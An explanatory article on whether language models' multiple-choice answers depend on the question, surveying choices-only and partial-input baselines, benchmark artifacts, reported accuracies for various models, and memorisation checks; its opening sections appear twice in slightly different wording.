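# Do multiple-choice answers depend on the question or only on the options? Choices-only tests and attribution in language models

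## What does it mean for an answer to depend on the question?

Multiple-choice tests are among the most common ways to evaluate large language models. A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that assigns probabilities to what comes next in any text it receives. Each test item consists of a question and a short list of options, of which one is correct and the rest (the distractors) are wrong. Researchers collect hundreds or thousands of items into a benchmark and report the share that a model answers correctly. Two of the best-known benchmarks are MMLU, which covers 57 subjects with four options per item, and ARC, a set of grade-school science questions. People usually interpret the score as a measure of knowledge or reasoning, which assumes that the model used the question to choose its answer.

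Many models still choose the right option after the question is deleted, which is a reason to doubt that their answers depend on the question. The implication of this result is less obvious than it seems, so an example helps.

The slides from a talk by Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger on their paper *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) include a multiple-choice item on finding all the zeros of the polynomial x³ + 2x + 2 in the finite field Z₇. The options are (A) 1, (B) 2, (C) 2, 3 and (D) 6. Z₇ contains only the numbers 0 to 6, and only remainders after division by 7 count, so a zero is any of these numbers that makes the polynomial a multiple of 7. Putting in 2 gives 8 + 4 + 2 = 14, and putting in 3 gives 27 + 6 + 2 = 35. None of the other five numbers works, so the answer is C. The slides also show a test-taker who knows nothing about finite fields but picks C because it is the only option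 with two numbers. This test-taker uses nothing in the question but gets the same mark as someone who works out the zeros.

### How a model takes the test

There are two main ways to get an answer from a model's probabilities. In the older one, the tester gives the model the question alone, computes how probable the text of each option is as a continuation, and takes the most probable. Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, pointed out that this probability depends on how ordinary an option's wording is as well as on whether it is correct, so a rare or oddly worded option loses probability even when it is right. They argued for putting the question and all the lettered options into one prompt and comparing the probabilities of the letters. *Chain of Thought Still Thinks Fast* (2024) describes the same procedure for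 a four-option item, where the model's answer is whichever of "A", "B", "C" and "D" has the highest probability after the prompt. The two papers use the term "cloze" for different methods. In many newer evaluations, the model writes its answer and the tester reads the letter from it.

Given a question q and options c₁ to c₄, the model answers the full prompt with the letter L that maximises P(L | q, c₁, c₂, c₃, c₄). A choices-only prompt leaves out q, so the model picks the letter that maximises P(L | c₁, c₂, c₃, c₄).

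The prompt format affects whether a model can guess by comparing the options. If the tester scores each option separately, the model cannot compare "2, 3" with "1", "2" and "6" and pick it for being the odd one out. It can when all four options are in one prompt. Robinson and colleagues count direct comparison between options as an advantage, and for capable models the gain was large. OpenAI's Codex scored 83.0% on OpenBookQA, a science benchmark, with the lettered format, against 65.6% with the best version of separate scoring.

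The lettered format also lets the letters influence the answer. GPT-3 did worse with this format (41.4%) than without it (57.4%), and in one example from Robinson and colleagues it preferred "A" both when A was pizza and when A was French beans. *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance* (2024) predicts such preferences from differences in how probable each letter is to begin with. An answer can therefore depend almost entirely on the order of the options, which testers can check by shuffling them.

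Some of the evidence comes from inside language models, nearly all of which are now transformers. A transformer splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. It passes these lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer updates the list at every token's position, partly through attention, which brings in information from other positions and gives some of them more weight than others. In models that generate text, attention runs only backwards, so a position can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. In older models such as BERT and RoBERTa, which much of the early work used, attention runs both ways. A text-generating model's answer comes from the last position, where the final list of numbers yields a probability for every possible next token, including answer letters such as "C".

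The question normally comes before the options, so the numbers the model computes at "2, 3" can already contain information about the polynomial when the last position uses them. Deleting the question removes its tokens and also changes what the model computes at the options.

### Chance and majority baselines

A choices-only score is meaningful only in comparison with the score expected from random guessing, which is one divided by the number of options: 25% with four options, 20% with five and 50% with two. On 1,000 four-option items, random guessing scores between about 22% and 28% in 95% of cases, so a score of 30% would be hard to attribute to luck, though it could easily be luck on a test of 100 items.

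The majority baseline is the score from always giving the most frequent answer in the dataset. If poor shuffling makes C correct 30% of the time, always answering C scores 30%. In tests with fixed labels instead of options, the majority baseline can be far above chance. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak et al., 2018) examines a two-label dataset where random guessing would score 50% and always giving the more common label would score 85.27%. The paper's own model, which received only half of each example, also scored 85.27%, having learned only which label was more common.

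Balepur and colleagues expected a choices-only prompt to score near the majority baseline, because answering without the question should amount to guessing. A score well above that baseline suggests that the options contain clues to the answer.

### Three claims that people run together

Suppose a model scores 45% on a four-option benchmark with the questions deleted. Two other claims lie between this score and the conclusion that the model ignores the questions.

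The first is that the options carry information about the answer, meaning that, given the options alone, some are more likely than others to be right. This is a fact about the dataset and doesn't depend on any language model. For the finite-field item, it would mean that options that stand out from their neighbours are correct more than a quarter of the time across the whole benchmark. One item cannot establish that, since the author of another test might include a two-number option precisely to catch guessers.

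The relevant test of this claim is the partial-input baseline. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the standard method: keep only the chosen part of the input in every training and test example, train a new model from scratch on the reduced training set, and measure its accuracy on the reduced test set. The paper adds that people cannot find patterns in the partial input by inspecting examples one at a time, because the patterns appear only in the aggregate. If any model does well on the reduced test set without having memorised it, the part that was kept contains information about the answer. A poor result proves much less, because that part may still contain patterns the model failed to learn.

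The second claim is that a particular model can use this information when it sees only the options. This ability varies between models, because one model may use a cue that another cannot. The test is to give that same model the choices-only prompt.

The third claim is reliance, meaning that the model uses the cue when the question is present. Neither test so far establishes this. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) stress in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* that a trained partial-input baseline is a different model from the one whose behaviour is in dispute. This objection seems not to apply to a modern language model, because the same model can take prompts with and without the question. But they also raise a second objection, which I think is more important for language models.

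## What does it mean for an answer to depend on the question?

Multiple-choice tests are among the most common ways to measure a large language model's knowledge. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to assign probabilities to what comes next in a text. Each test item consists of a question and a short list of options, one of them correct and the rest (the distractors) wrong. Researchers collect hundreds or thousands of items into a benchmark and report the share that a model answers correctly. Two of the best-known benchmarks are MMLU, which covers 57 subjects with four options per item, and ARC, a set of grade-school science questions. People usually treat the score as a measure of knowledge or reasoning, which assumes that the model used the question to choose its answer.

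Many models still choose the right option without the question, which is a reason to doubt that their answers depend on it. The implications of this result are less obvious than they look.

The slides for a talk by Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger on their paper *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) include a multiple-choice item in which the task is to find all the zeros of the polynomial x³ + 2x + 2 in the finite field Z₇. The options are (A) 1, (B) 2, (C) 2, 3 and (D) 6. Z₇ contains only the numbers 0 to 6, and only remainders after division by 7 count, so a zero is any of these numbers that makes the polynomial a multiple of 7. Putting in 2 gives 8 + 4 + 2 = 14, and putting in 3 gives 27 + 6 + 2 = 35. None of the other five numbers works, so the answer is C. The slides also show a test-taker who knows nothing about finite fields and picks C because it is the only option with two numbers. This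 guess gets the same mark as working out the zeros, although it uses nothing in the question.

### How a model takes the test

There are two main ways to get an answer from a model's probabilities. In the older one, the tester gives the model the question alone, computes how probable the text of each option is as a continuation, and takes the most probable option. Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, pointed out that a rare or oddly worded option loses probability this way even when it is correct. They argued for the second way, which is to put the question and all the lettered options into one prompt and compare the probabilities of the letters. *Chain of Thought Still Thinks Fast* (2024) describes the same procedure for a four-option item, taking whichever of "A", "B", "C" and "D" has the highest probability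 after the prompt as the model's answer. Other evaluations let the model write its answer and take the letter from that text.

Given a question q and options c₁ to c₄, the model picks the letter L that maximises P(L | q, c₁, c₂, c₃, c₄). A choices-only prompt omits q, so the model picks the letter that maximises P(L | c₁, c₂, c₃, c₄).

If the tester scores each option separately, the model never sees "2, 3" next to "1", "2" and "6", so it cannot pick "2, 3" for being the odd one out. It can if all four options are in one prompt. Robinson and colleagues count direct comparison between options as an advantage of the single prompt, and for capable models the gain was large. OpenAI's Codex scored 83.0% on the science benchmark OpenBookQA with the lettered options in one prompt, against 65.6% with the best version of the older method, which scores them separately.

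The lettered format also lets the letters themselves affect the answer. The older GPT-3 did worse with this format (41.4% against 57.4%), and in one example it chose "A" whether A was pizza or French beans. *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance* (2024) predicts such preferences from how probable each letter is to begin with. An answer can therefore depend almost entirely on the order of the options, which testers can check by shuffling them.

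Some of the evidence comes from inside the models, nearly all of which are now transformers. A transformer splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. A stack of layers, often several dozen, then updates the list at every token's position. Each layer does this partly through attention, which brings in information from other positions and gives some of them more weight than others. In models that generate text, a position can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. These models use the final list at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token, including an answer such as "C". In older models such as BERT and RoBERTa, which much of the early work used, attention runs in both directions.

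The question usually comes before the options, so the model's activations at "2, 3" can already contain information about the polynomial when the last position uses them. Deleting the question removes the question's tokens and also changes what the model computes at the options.

### Chance and majority baselines

Interpreting a choices-only score requires knowing the chance baseline, which is the score expected from random guessing. It equals one divided by the number of options, so it is 25% with four options, 20% with five and 50% with two. On a test of 1,000 four-option items, random guessing scores between about 22% and 28% about 95% of the time, so a score of 30% is unlikely to be luck. On a test of only 100 such items, luck could easily produce a score of 30%.

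The majority baseline is the score from always giving the most frequent answer in the dataset. If poor shuffling makes C the correct answer 30% of the time, always answering C scores 30%. In tests with fixed labels instead of options, the majority baseline can be far higher than the score from random guessing. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, examined a two-label dataset on which random guessing would score 50% and always giving the more common label would score 85.27%. Their model, which received only half of each example, also scored 85.27%, well above random guessing but no better than the majority baseline.

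Balepur and colleagues expected a choices-only prompt to score near the majority baseline, because a model without the question should have to guess. A score well above that baseline suggests that the options contain clues to the correct answer.

### Three claims that people run together

Suppose a model scores 45% on a four-option benchmark with the questions deleted. We should consider two weaker claims before concluding that the model ignores the questions.

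The weakest claim is that the options carry information about the answer, so that, given the options alone, some are more likely than others to be right. This is a fact about the dataset and doesn't depend on any language model. For the finite-field item, it would mean that options that stand out from their neighbours are correct more than a quarter of the time across the whole benchmark. One item cannot establish that, because another test might include a two-number option to catch guessers.

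The relevant test for this claim is the partial-input baseline. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) describe the standard method, which is to cut every training and test example down to one chosen part of the input, train a new model from scratch on the reduced training set, and measure its accuracy on the reduced test set. They add that people cannot find the patterns such a model uses by inspecting examples one at a time, because the patterns show up only in the aggregate. If any model does well on the reduced test set without having memorised it, the chosen part contains information that helps predict the answer. A poor result proves much less, because a baseline can fail even when that information is present.

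A somewhat stronger claim is that a particular model can use this information when it sees only the options. Models differ in this ability, and one may be able to use a cue that another cannot. Testing the claim therefore requires giving the choices-only prompt to the model in question.

Reliance is the strongest of the three and the one people usually care about. It means that the model does use the cue when the question is there, which neither test so far establishes. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) notes that a successful partial-input baseline "shows that a cue exists, not that models use it". A trained baseline is a different model from the one whose behaviour is in dispute. This objection seems not to apply to a modern language model, because the same model can take both prompts. But Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial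 Inputs with Counterfactuals*, raise the further objection that a model built for the whole input may behave differently on part of it because partial inputs are unfamiliar. A student who gets an exam paper with the questions torn off will look for odd ones out, which says little about how the same student handles an ordinary exam. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, make a similar argument about learning. A person who trains on examples with the context missing has to rely on giveaways, but with all the data available may still learn to do the task properly.

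To test reliance, testers keep the whole prompt and change something in it. For example, changing the last 2 in the finite-field item's polynomial to a 3 gives x³ + 2x + 3, whose only zero is 6 (216 + 12 + 3 = 231, which is 33 times 7). This makes the item a conflict test, because the right answer is now D while the odd one out is still C. A model that switches to D has very probably used the question, but one that stays with C may have relied on the cue or made an arithmetic mistake. Testers therefore need many such items to see whether errors fall mostly on the cued option. Srikanth and Rudinger made such edits by hand. Elazar and colleagues use a less laborious method, swapping in the missing part from another, randomly chosen example and counting how often the model's prediction changes.

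In the unedited item, the options alone suggest C and the algebra also gives C. Either is enough to reach C, so the answer doesn't show which one the model used. Researchers try to find out with attribution methods, which assign each part of the input a share of the credit, or by intervening on the model's internal states.

### From missing premises to missing questions

Testing models on half the input developed mostly in work on a different task, natural language inference. A system receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). To build SNLI, a large dataset for this task, researchers showed paid crowd workers a premise and had them write one hypothesis for each label.

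The workers who wrote SNLI's hypotheses took shortcuts that often revealed the label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple word-counting classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got 67.0% of SNLI right, while always guessing the most common label would get 34.3%. Given a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote a contradiction by saying she was *not* taking money for them. Across the dataset, words like "nobody" and "no" pointed to contradiction, and generic words such as "animal" and "outdoors" pointed to entailment. Neutral hypotheses tended to be long because workers wrote them by adding a detail or a purpose.

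Gururangan and colleagues also examined whether models rely on the dataset's artifacts. They split the test set into easy examples, which their classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong, and ran three strong full-input models on both. The models scored 92% to 93% on the easy part and 69% to 73% on the hard part, and they concluded that such models "rely heavily" on the artifacts. The gap fits that conclusion, but it would also appear if examples without giveaways were simply harder. A model that relied only on the classifier's cues would have failed nearly all the hard examples, where those cues lead to the wrong label, but these models got about seven in ten right.

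Poliak and colleagues ran the same kind of baseline on ten inference datasets in the same year and beat the majority baseline on six. On one of them, the hypothesis-only model scored 86.57%, above the best published result for systems that had both sentences (80.6%). They considered it more legitimate for a system to judge a hypothesis from background knowledge than from statistical quirks of the data, even though both approaches ignore the premise. Crowd workers are not the only source of these quirks. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found them in hypotheses written by language models.

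Kaushik and Lipton (2018) ran the same kind of test on reading comprehension in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*. They assigned questions to passages at random or filled the passages with gibberish, then retrained existing systems. Results varied widely by benchmark. On 14 of the 20 tasks in bAbI, a set of short artificial stories, systems with the passage but no usable question scored above 50%. On the verb items of a test made from children's books, a system scored 55.7% with only the question and 52.5% with the story as well. Scores on SQuAD, where the answer is a stretch of text in the passage, depended far more on having both the passage and the question. A system given both scored 79.1 on a measure of word overlap, compared with 14.8 for the passage alone and 4.0 for the question alone.

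A choices-only test removes the question from a multiple-choice item and keeps the options. An early case involved the Story Cloze task, in which a system reads a four-sentence story and chooses between two endings. Poliak and colleagues cite work from 2017 that got the best result at the time by ignoring the story and classifying the writing style of the endings.

Richardson and Sabharwal (2019), in *What Does My QA Model Know?*, used options-only baselines while building a test. They generated five-option items from a dictionary and from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and trained several models on the options alone. One type scored each option separately. Another compared the options and picked the one least like the rest, which is roughly the rule the finite-field guesser used. An options-only model scored 56% on the first version of the dictionary items, against 20% by chance,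 partly because many distractors came from dictionary entries with no example sentence. After the researchers removed those distractors, the same kind of model scored about 32%.

A second set, which asks what category a word belongs to, was hard to repair. An options-only model built on RoBERTa still scored 57.3%, while one built on older word representations scored 46.0% on the same items. Richardson and Sabharwal could not identify the cue. The stronger model scored higher with identical options, so we need separate terms for the information in a dataset and a model's ability to use it.

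All of these baselines had to learn the giveaways from training examples with the same flaws. In 2024, Balepur and colleagues skipped this training and prompted an ordinary language model with the options but not the question, plus at most 25 worked examples. Newer models also beat chance without the question, including all twelve that Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*.

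## How accurate are models when the question is removed?

In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur and colleagues gave four open models the options without the question. The smallest was Microsoft's Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the largest was Meta's LLaMA-2, with 70 billion. The other two were Falcon 40B and Mixtral 8x7B. The items, each with four options, came from ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short text.

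Every prompt began with worked examples: 25 for ARC, ten for HellaSwag and five for MMLU. In the choices-only prompts, the examples also lacked questions and showed only four options and the letter of the right one. The examples show the model that it should produce a letter even without a question. They may also reveal a little about what right answers look like in that dataset, so the researchers recommend testing prompts without examples in follow-up work. They scored any output other than one of the four letters as a random guess, worth 0.25 of a mark. Marking those outputs as wrong did not change their conclusions.

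Choices-only accuracy was significantly above the majority baseline in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The highest score was LLaMA-2's 58.5% on HellaSwag, 33 points above that baseline. HellaSwag is the only one of the three benchmarks in which people wrote the right answers and a language model wrote the distractors, so the right and wrong answers may differ in style. Larger models tended to score higher without the question, so the problem might grow as models improved.

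### Newer models, with and without reasoning

The 2024 models answered immediately. Many later models can write out their reasoning first, which might help them exploit the options. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, which appeared in October 2025 and at the ACL conference in July 2026, tests this on 12 models from six families, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3. Balepur and colleagues drew 1,000 random items from each of ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, a graduate-level benchmark covering 285 subjects with up to ten options per item. They used no worked examples. The choices-only prompt told the model that the question was missing and asked it to use any strategy necessary to find the right answer. Each model took every test twice, once answering directly and once reasoning first.

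Without the question, GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Reasoning produced a significant gain in 15 of the 36 choices-only combinations of model and benchmark. With the full prompt it did so in 25 of 36 (the paper's introduction gives 27). Exact choices-only scores for six of the models show how uneven the gains were:

| Model | ARC, direct | ARC, reasoning | MMLU, direct | MMLU, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
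| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 45.3% | 48.4% | 41.7% | 44.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.1% | 53.5% | 46.5% | 45.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 46.4% | 52.9% | 42.6% | 49.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.1% | 51.8% | 45.7% | 48.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 43.3% | 44.4% | 39.7% | 38.9% |
| Command R | 45.3% | 44.4% | 38.8% | 40.4% |

GPT-5 Mini gained more than six points on both benchmarks, while the scores of Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R hardly changed. A score near 50% on 1,000 items has a margin of error of about three points either way, and each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller differences in the table could be noise. Even the lowest score is almost 14 points above the 25% expected by chance, which is too large a gap to be noise.

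When the researchers set GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 to low, medium and high reasoning effort, the reasoning became significantly longer, but choices-only accuracy did not rise significantly. They suggest that the models approach the items in much the same way however long they reason. Accuracy with the full prompt didn't rise significantly either, so the flat result may be due more to these benchmarks or effort settings than to guessing without a question.

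The wording of the prompt had a larger effect in some cases. With a standard prompt from the evaluation library Inspect, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's choices-only score on ARC fell from 48.4% to 41.3% when the model reasoned first. A preliminary analysis attributed such drops mainly to models declining to answer, which the instruction to use any strategy discourages. When the researchers added "I don't know" as a fifth option, GPT-5 Mini's score with reasoning fell from 52.9% to 48.5%, and a few other scores rose slightly. None of these changes brought a model close to chance, but they mean that a choices-only score depends partly on how strongly the prompt encourages guessing, and that a better prompt might raise the score.

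On ARC and MMLU, the models did far better with the full prompt than with only the options. On SuperGPQA, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R scored about as well without the question as with it when they answered directly. One interpretation is that their full-prompt scores come from cues in the options. Another is that the questions were too hard for these models to answer directly, so having the question helped them little. The gap widened noticeably when the same models reasoned first, so they could use some of the information in the questions. That supports the second interpretation for at least some items, but it doesn't show what the direct answers were based on.

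### Models trained on the options alone

All of these models worked from a prompt, but a model trained on thousands of items with the questions removed can learn much more about how a particular benchmark's right answers differ from its distractors.

Even very crude training helps a little. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) includes a baseline that picks whichever option was most often correct in the training data. It scored 28.09% on 3,842 medical questions, about three points above chance, with a margin of error of 1.6 points.

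Training a language model on the options has a much larger effect. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model with about four billion parameters, to pick the right option without seeing the question. They used a benchmark's own training set where one existed. Otherwise, they split the test set in half at random, trained on one half and measured accuracy on the other.

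These benchmarks have different numbers of options, so raw scores are hard to compare. The last column of the table below gives each score as a share of the distance from chance to 100%, calculated as (score − chance) / (100% − chance). If a model reliably answered some items correctly and guessed at random on the rest, this would be the share it answered reliably.

| Benchmark | Options | Chance | Trained on options alone | Share of the distance to 100% |
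|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | 2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| HellaSwag | 4 | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | 4 | 25% | 93% | 91% |
| MMLU | 4 | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMMU-Pro | 10 | 10% | 51% | 46% |

Without the question, the trained model scored 39% on MMLU and 41% on MMLU-Pro. The MMLU-Pro score is much further above chance because that test has ten options instead of four. The model covered 34% of the distance from chance to a perfect score on MMLU-Pro, against 19% on MMLU. MMLU-Pro's makers had GPT-4 Turbo write the extra distractors to make the test harder, but Chandak and colleagues suspect that distractors written by language models are easier to tell from right answers. They got 61% on a replication of MMLU in which a language model had written the questions and all the options. The model scored 51% on MMMU-Pro,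 a test of understanding images, without seeing the image or the question.

Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro when researchers prompted it with only the options, and 41% after they trained it. A prompted model can use its knowledge of the subject and some general expectations about tests, but it has little way of knowing which expectations hold for this benchmark. For example, one chemistry item has nine options that end in "J/K" and a tenth that is just 0. A prompted model may notice the odd one out, but it would need to see many items with their answers to learn whether such options tend to be right.

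Training can also reverse a conclusion about a benchmark. Without the question, prompted models do worse on GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up subset of HellaSwag, than on the original, which suggests that the cleaning worked. But the trained model scored higher on GoldenSwag (93%) than on HellaSwag (87%). The cleaning evidently removed cues that prompted models use but left others that a model can learn.

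The trained score is still not the most that anyone could get from the options. For a given set of options c, let P(i | c) be the probability that option i is the right one, given how the benchmark's authors produce items. The best possible guesser always picks the option with the highest probability, so its accuracy is

A* = the average over items of maxᵢ P(i | c).

No rule that uses only the options can beat A* except by luck on a finite test, so a trained model's accuracy on new items is an estimate of a lower bound on A*. Chandak and colleagues express A* in terms of total variation distance, which measures how different two probability distributions are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). With two options in random order, the guesser has to distinguish items whose first option is correct from items whose second option is correct. If the total variation distance between the distributions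 of these two kinds of item is D, then A* = (1 + D)/2. A score of 83% on TruthfulQA v2 therefore implies that D is at least about 0.66.

Chandak and colleagues also trained DeBERTa, an older model with about 500 million parameters. It did about as well as Qwen3-4B on TruthfulQA v2, MMLU and HellaSwag, but it did not learn even its training examples on the two text benchmarks with ten options. Qwen3-4B's 41% on MMLU-Pro shows that the options there do contain cues that DeBERTa missed.

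How a model is trained seems to matter less. Balepur and colleagues trained two versions of the three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. One was trained to give the right letter directly, and the other by reinforcement learning that rewarded reasoning ending in the right letter. Both versions beat chance without the question on ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA. Reinforcement learning improved accuracy more with the full prompt than with the choices alone, where it had no large advantage over direct training.

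A strong model can sometimes score very high without any training on the benchmark. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) took a majority vote of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which solved 83% of TruthfulQA items from the options alone. Only 6% remained once they excluded items where the models had correctly guessed the missing question. Training on the options and prompting a more capable model are therefore separate ways to raise the score, and a low score from a weak prompted model doesn't show that either would fail.

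### Reading comprehension without the passage

*No Question, No Passage, No Problem*, a paper from a 2025 NeurIPS workshop, reports that language models consistently beat the majority baseline on five reading comprehension benchmarks when they see only the answer options, without the passage or question. One prompt told the models to eliminate distractors and another told them to imagine a suitable passage. Both gave accuracy close to that of the plain choices-only prompt.

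This test of multiple-choice reading comprehension is new only for prompted language models, though the workshop paper presents it as new without that qualification. *Possible Stories* (2022) had already trained a large DeBERTa model on the options alone for three reading benchmarks, RACE, QuAIL and CosmosQA, and found the options informative. The same model did worse on that paper's own dataset, for which crowd workers had written several questions for each set of options. If two questions share their options but have different right answers, a rule that uses only the options can get at most one of them right.

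Removing the passage and the question together shows how well a model can answer from the options alone, but researchers have to remove them separately to learn what each one adds.

### Removing one input at a time

Medical exam items with images suit this kind of test because they have a question text, an image and options. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, collected 7,706 such items from six sources, including the image quiz of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They tested models with four combinations of inputs, all of which included the options. Random guessing would score about 22%. The results below are averages over 13 configurations of open models from the Qwen and MedGemma families. A model that can run with or without extended reasoning may count as two configurations.

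| | Without the question text | With the question text |
|---|---|---|
| Without the image | 29.71% | 53.96% |
| With the image | 43.84% | 62.63% |

With only the options, accuracy here is about 7.6 points above chance, a much smaller margin than on ARC or HellaSwag. Adding the question text raises accuracy by 24.25 points when the model has no image (53.96 − 29.71) and by 18.79 points when it has one (62.63 − 43.84). The image adds 14.13 points without the question text and 8.67 points with it.

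Each input improves accuracy less when the other is already present. If the two contributions simply added up, the full prompt would score 29.71 + 24.25 + 14.13 = 68.09%, which is 5.46 points more than the models achieved. This overlap is expected in medical cases, where the patient's history and the scan often point to the same diagnosis. The question text's contribution therefore depends on the order in which the inputs are added. It is 24.25 points if the text is added first and 18.79 if it is added last.

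The comparison also shows that models can pass much of an apparent test of image reading without the image. They scored 53.96 points with only the question and options, compared with 62.63 when they also had the image. *MIRAGE*, which Asadi and colleagues published in March 2026, also removes images but keeps the questions, so it doesn't measure how accurate models are without the question.

For two smaller models, Wang and colleagues also counted how many items each solved in at least one of two conditions, which helps interpret the narrow gaps on SuperGPQA. On the 2,000 items from one source, MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.4-nano scored 20.25% from the options alone and 24.80% when it also had the question text. Although these scores are less than five points apart, the model solved mostly different items in the two conditions. It solved 36.70% of the items in at least one condition, so it solved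 20.25 + 24.80 − 36.70 = 8.35%, or 167 items, in both. Two unrelated sets of correct answers would overlap on about 5% of the items.

Of the items GPT-5.4-nano got right with the question text, it got only about a third right without that text. Both scores are close to the 20% expected from guessing among five options, so luck accounts for many of the correct answers in each condition. Even so, the example shows that two nearly equal averages can come from largely different items. Testers who find a small gap between full and choices-only accuracy need to compare answers item by item before concluding that the question made no difference.

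### Models released in 2026

The same medical items provide results for newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family and Alibaba's Qwen3.5:

| Model | Options only | Full prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 25.8% | 44.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 31.6% | 60.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.1% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 25.1% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 29.4% | 58.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 31.4% | 68.0% |

GPT-5.4 scores 29.2 points higher than GPT-5.4-nano with the full prompt and 6.3 points higher with only the options. The Qwen3.5 family shows a similar pattern. Larger models are better at answering from the options alone, as in the 2024 experiment, but on these items they gain far more from the question and the image. Better guessing from the options cannot explain most of the difference in full-prompt scores between small and large models.

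The options contain more information than GPT-5.4 extracted from them. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B to answer without the question or the image, and it scored 38.12%, compared with 27.6% when the same model was only prompted. This comparison is looser than the one for MMLU-Pro because the trained version answered a smaller set of 3,743 items. It also received the name of each item's source and some ready-made facts about the options, such as which was longest. Its accuracy varied greatly by source. It scored 57.78% on MedThinkVQA but only 26.46% on MedXpertQA-MM, with chance at 20% for both.

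One of the 2026 models had much higher choices-only accuracy on a set of legal questions. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Amazon's Nova Pro on 400 four-option items in Ukrainian that had already passed a screening step. The study used five prompt wordings to check that the results did not depend on the prompt. These included one that omitted the word "legal", one that only said to choose an option and one that called the task a guessing game. GPT-5.6 scored about 52% with the original wording and never below 46.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 34% with the original wording and 31.0% with its worst, still significantly above chance. Nova Pro stayed at chance with every wording.

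The 18-point gap between GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 is several times larger than the variation between wordings for either model, which was three to six points. Anyone who checked these items only with Nova Pro would have found no sign that the options gave information about the answer, whichever of the five wordings they used. A benchmark that passes the test with one model therefore needs to be retested when a stronger one comes out.

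## How can a model find the right option without the question?

A model could beat chance on the options alone in several ways. It could remember the item from its training data, favour options that look like right answers, or compare the options and choose the one that stands out. It could also guess the question from the options and answer it. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur and colleagues designed prompts to test each explanation and ran them on the four models and three benchmarks from their choices-only experiment.

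### Memorisation

Training data for language models comes largely from the web, where many benchmark items appear with their answers. A model that has seen an item often enough may recall the letter of the right answer. To check for this, the researchers wrote three prompts that keep the question but give no way to tell one option from another. One repeats the correct option four times, so the finite-field item would have "2, 3" under A, B, C and D. Another lists the four letters with nothing after them, and the third has no options at all. Finding the zeros of the polynomial doesn't help a model choose a letter in these prompts, so it can do better than guessing only if it remembers the letter C.

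The three memorisation prompts gave 36 scores across the models and benchmarks, and only one was above the majority baseline, by a small margin. For memory alone to explain LLaMA-2's 58.5% on HellaSwag, the model would have to have memorised the correct letters for about 45% of the items and guessed on the rest. In that case, it should also have scored far above the baseline on the memorisation prompts.

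This is good evidence against exact memorisation, but it does not rule out other kinds of leakage. Balepur and colleagues point out that their test would not detect a model trained on the test items with the options in a different order, and they assume that nobody did this on purpose. Accidental leakage would also go undetected. For example, a model might have been trained on a flashcard site that gives the question with its answer in words. It could then reproduce the answer "2, 3", but that would not help it choose an option in a memorisation prompt where every option reads "2, 3" or is blank. The memorisation prompts also use the question as the cue, whereas a choices-only prompt contains only the options. A model that can identify an item from its list of options could therefore succeed on the choices-only prompt and fail all three memorisation prompts.

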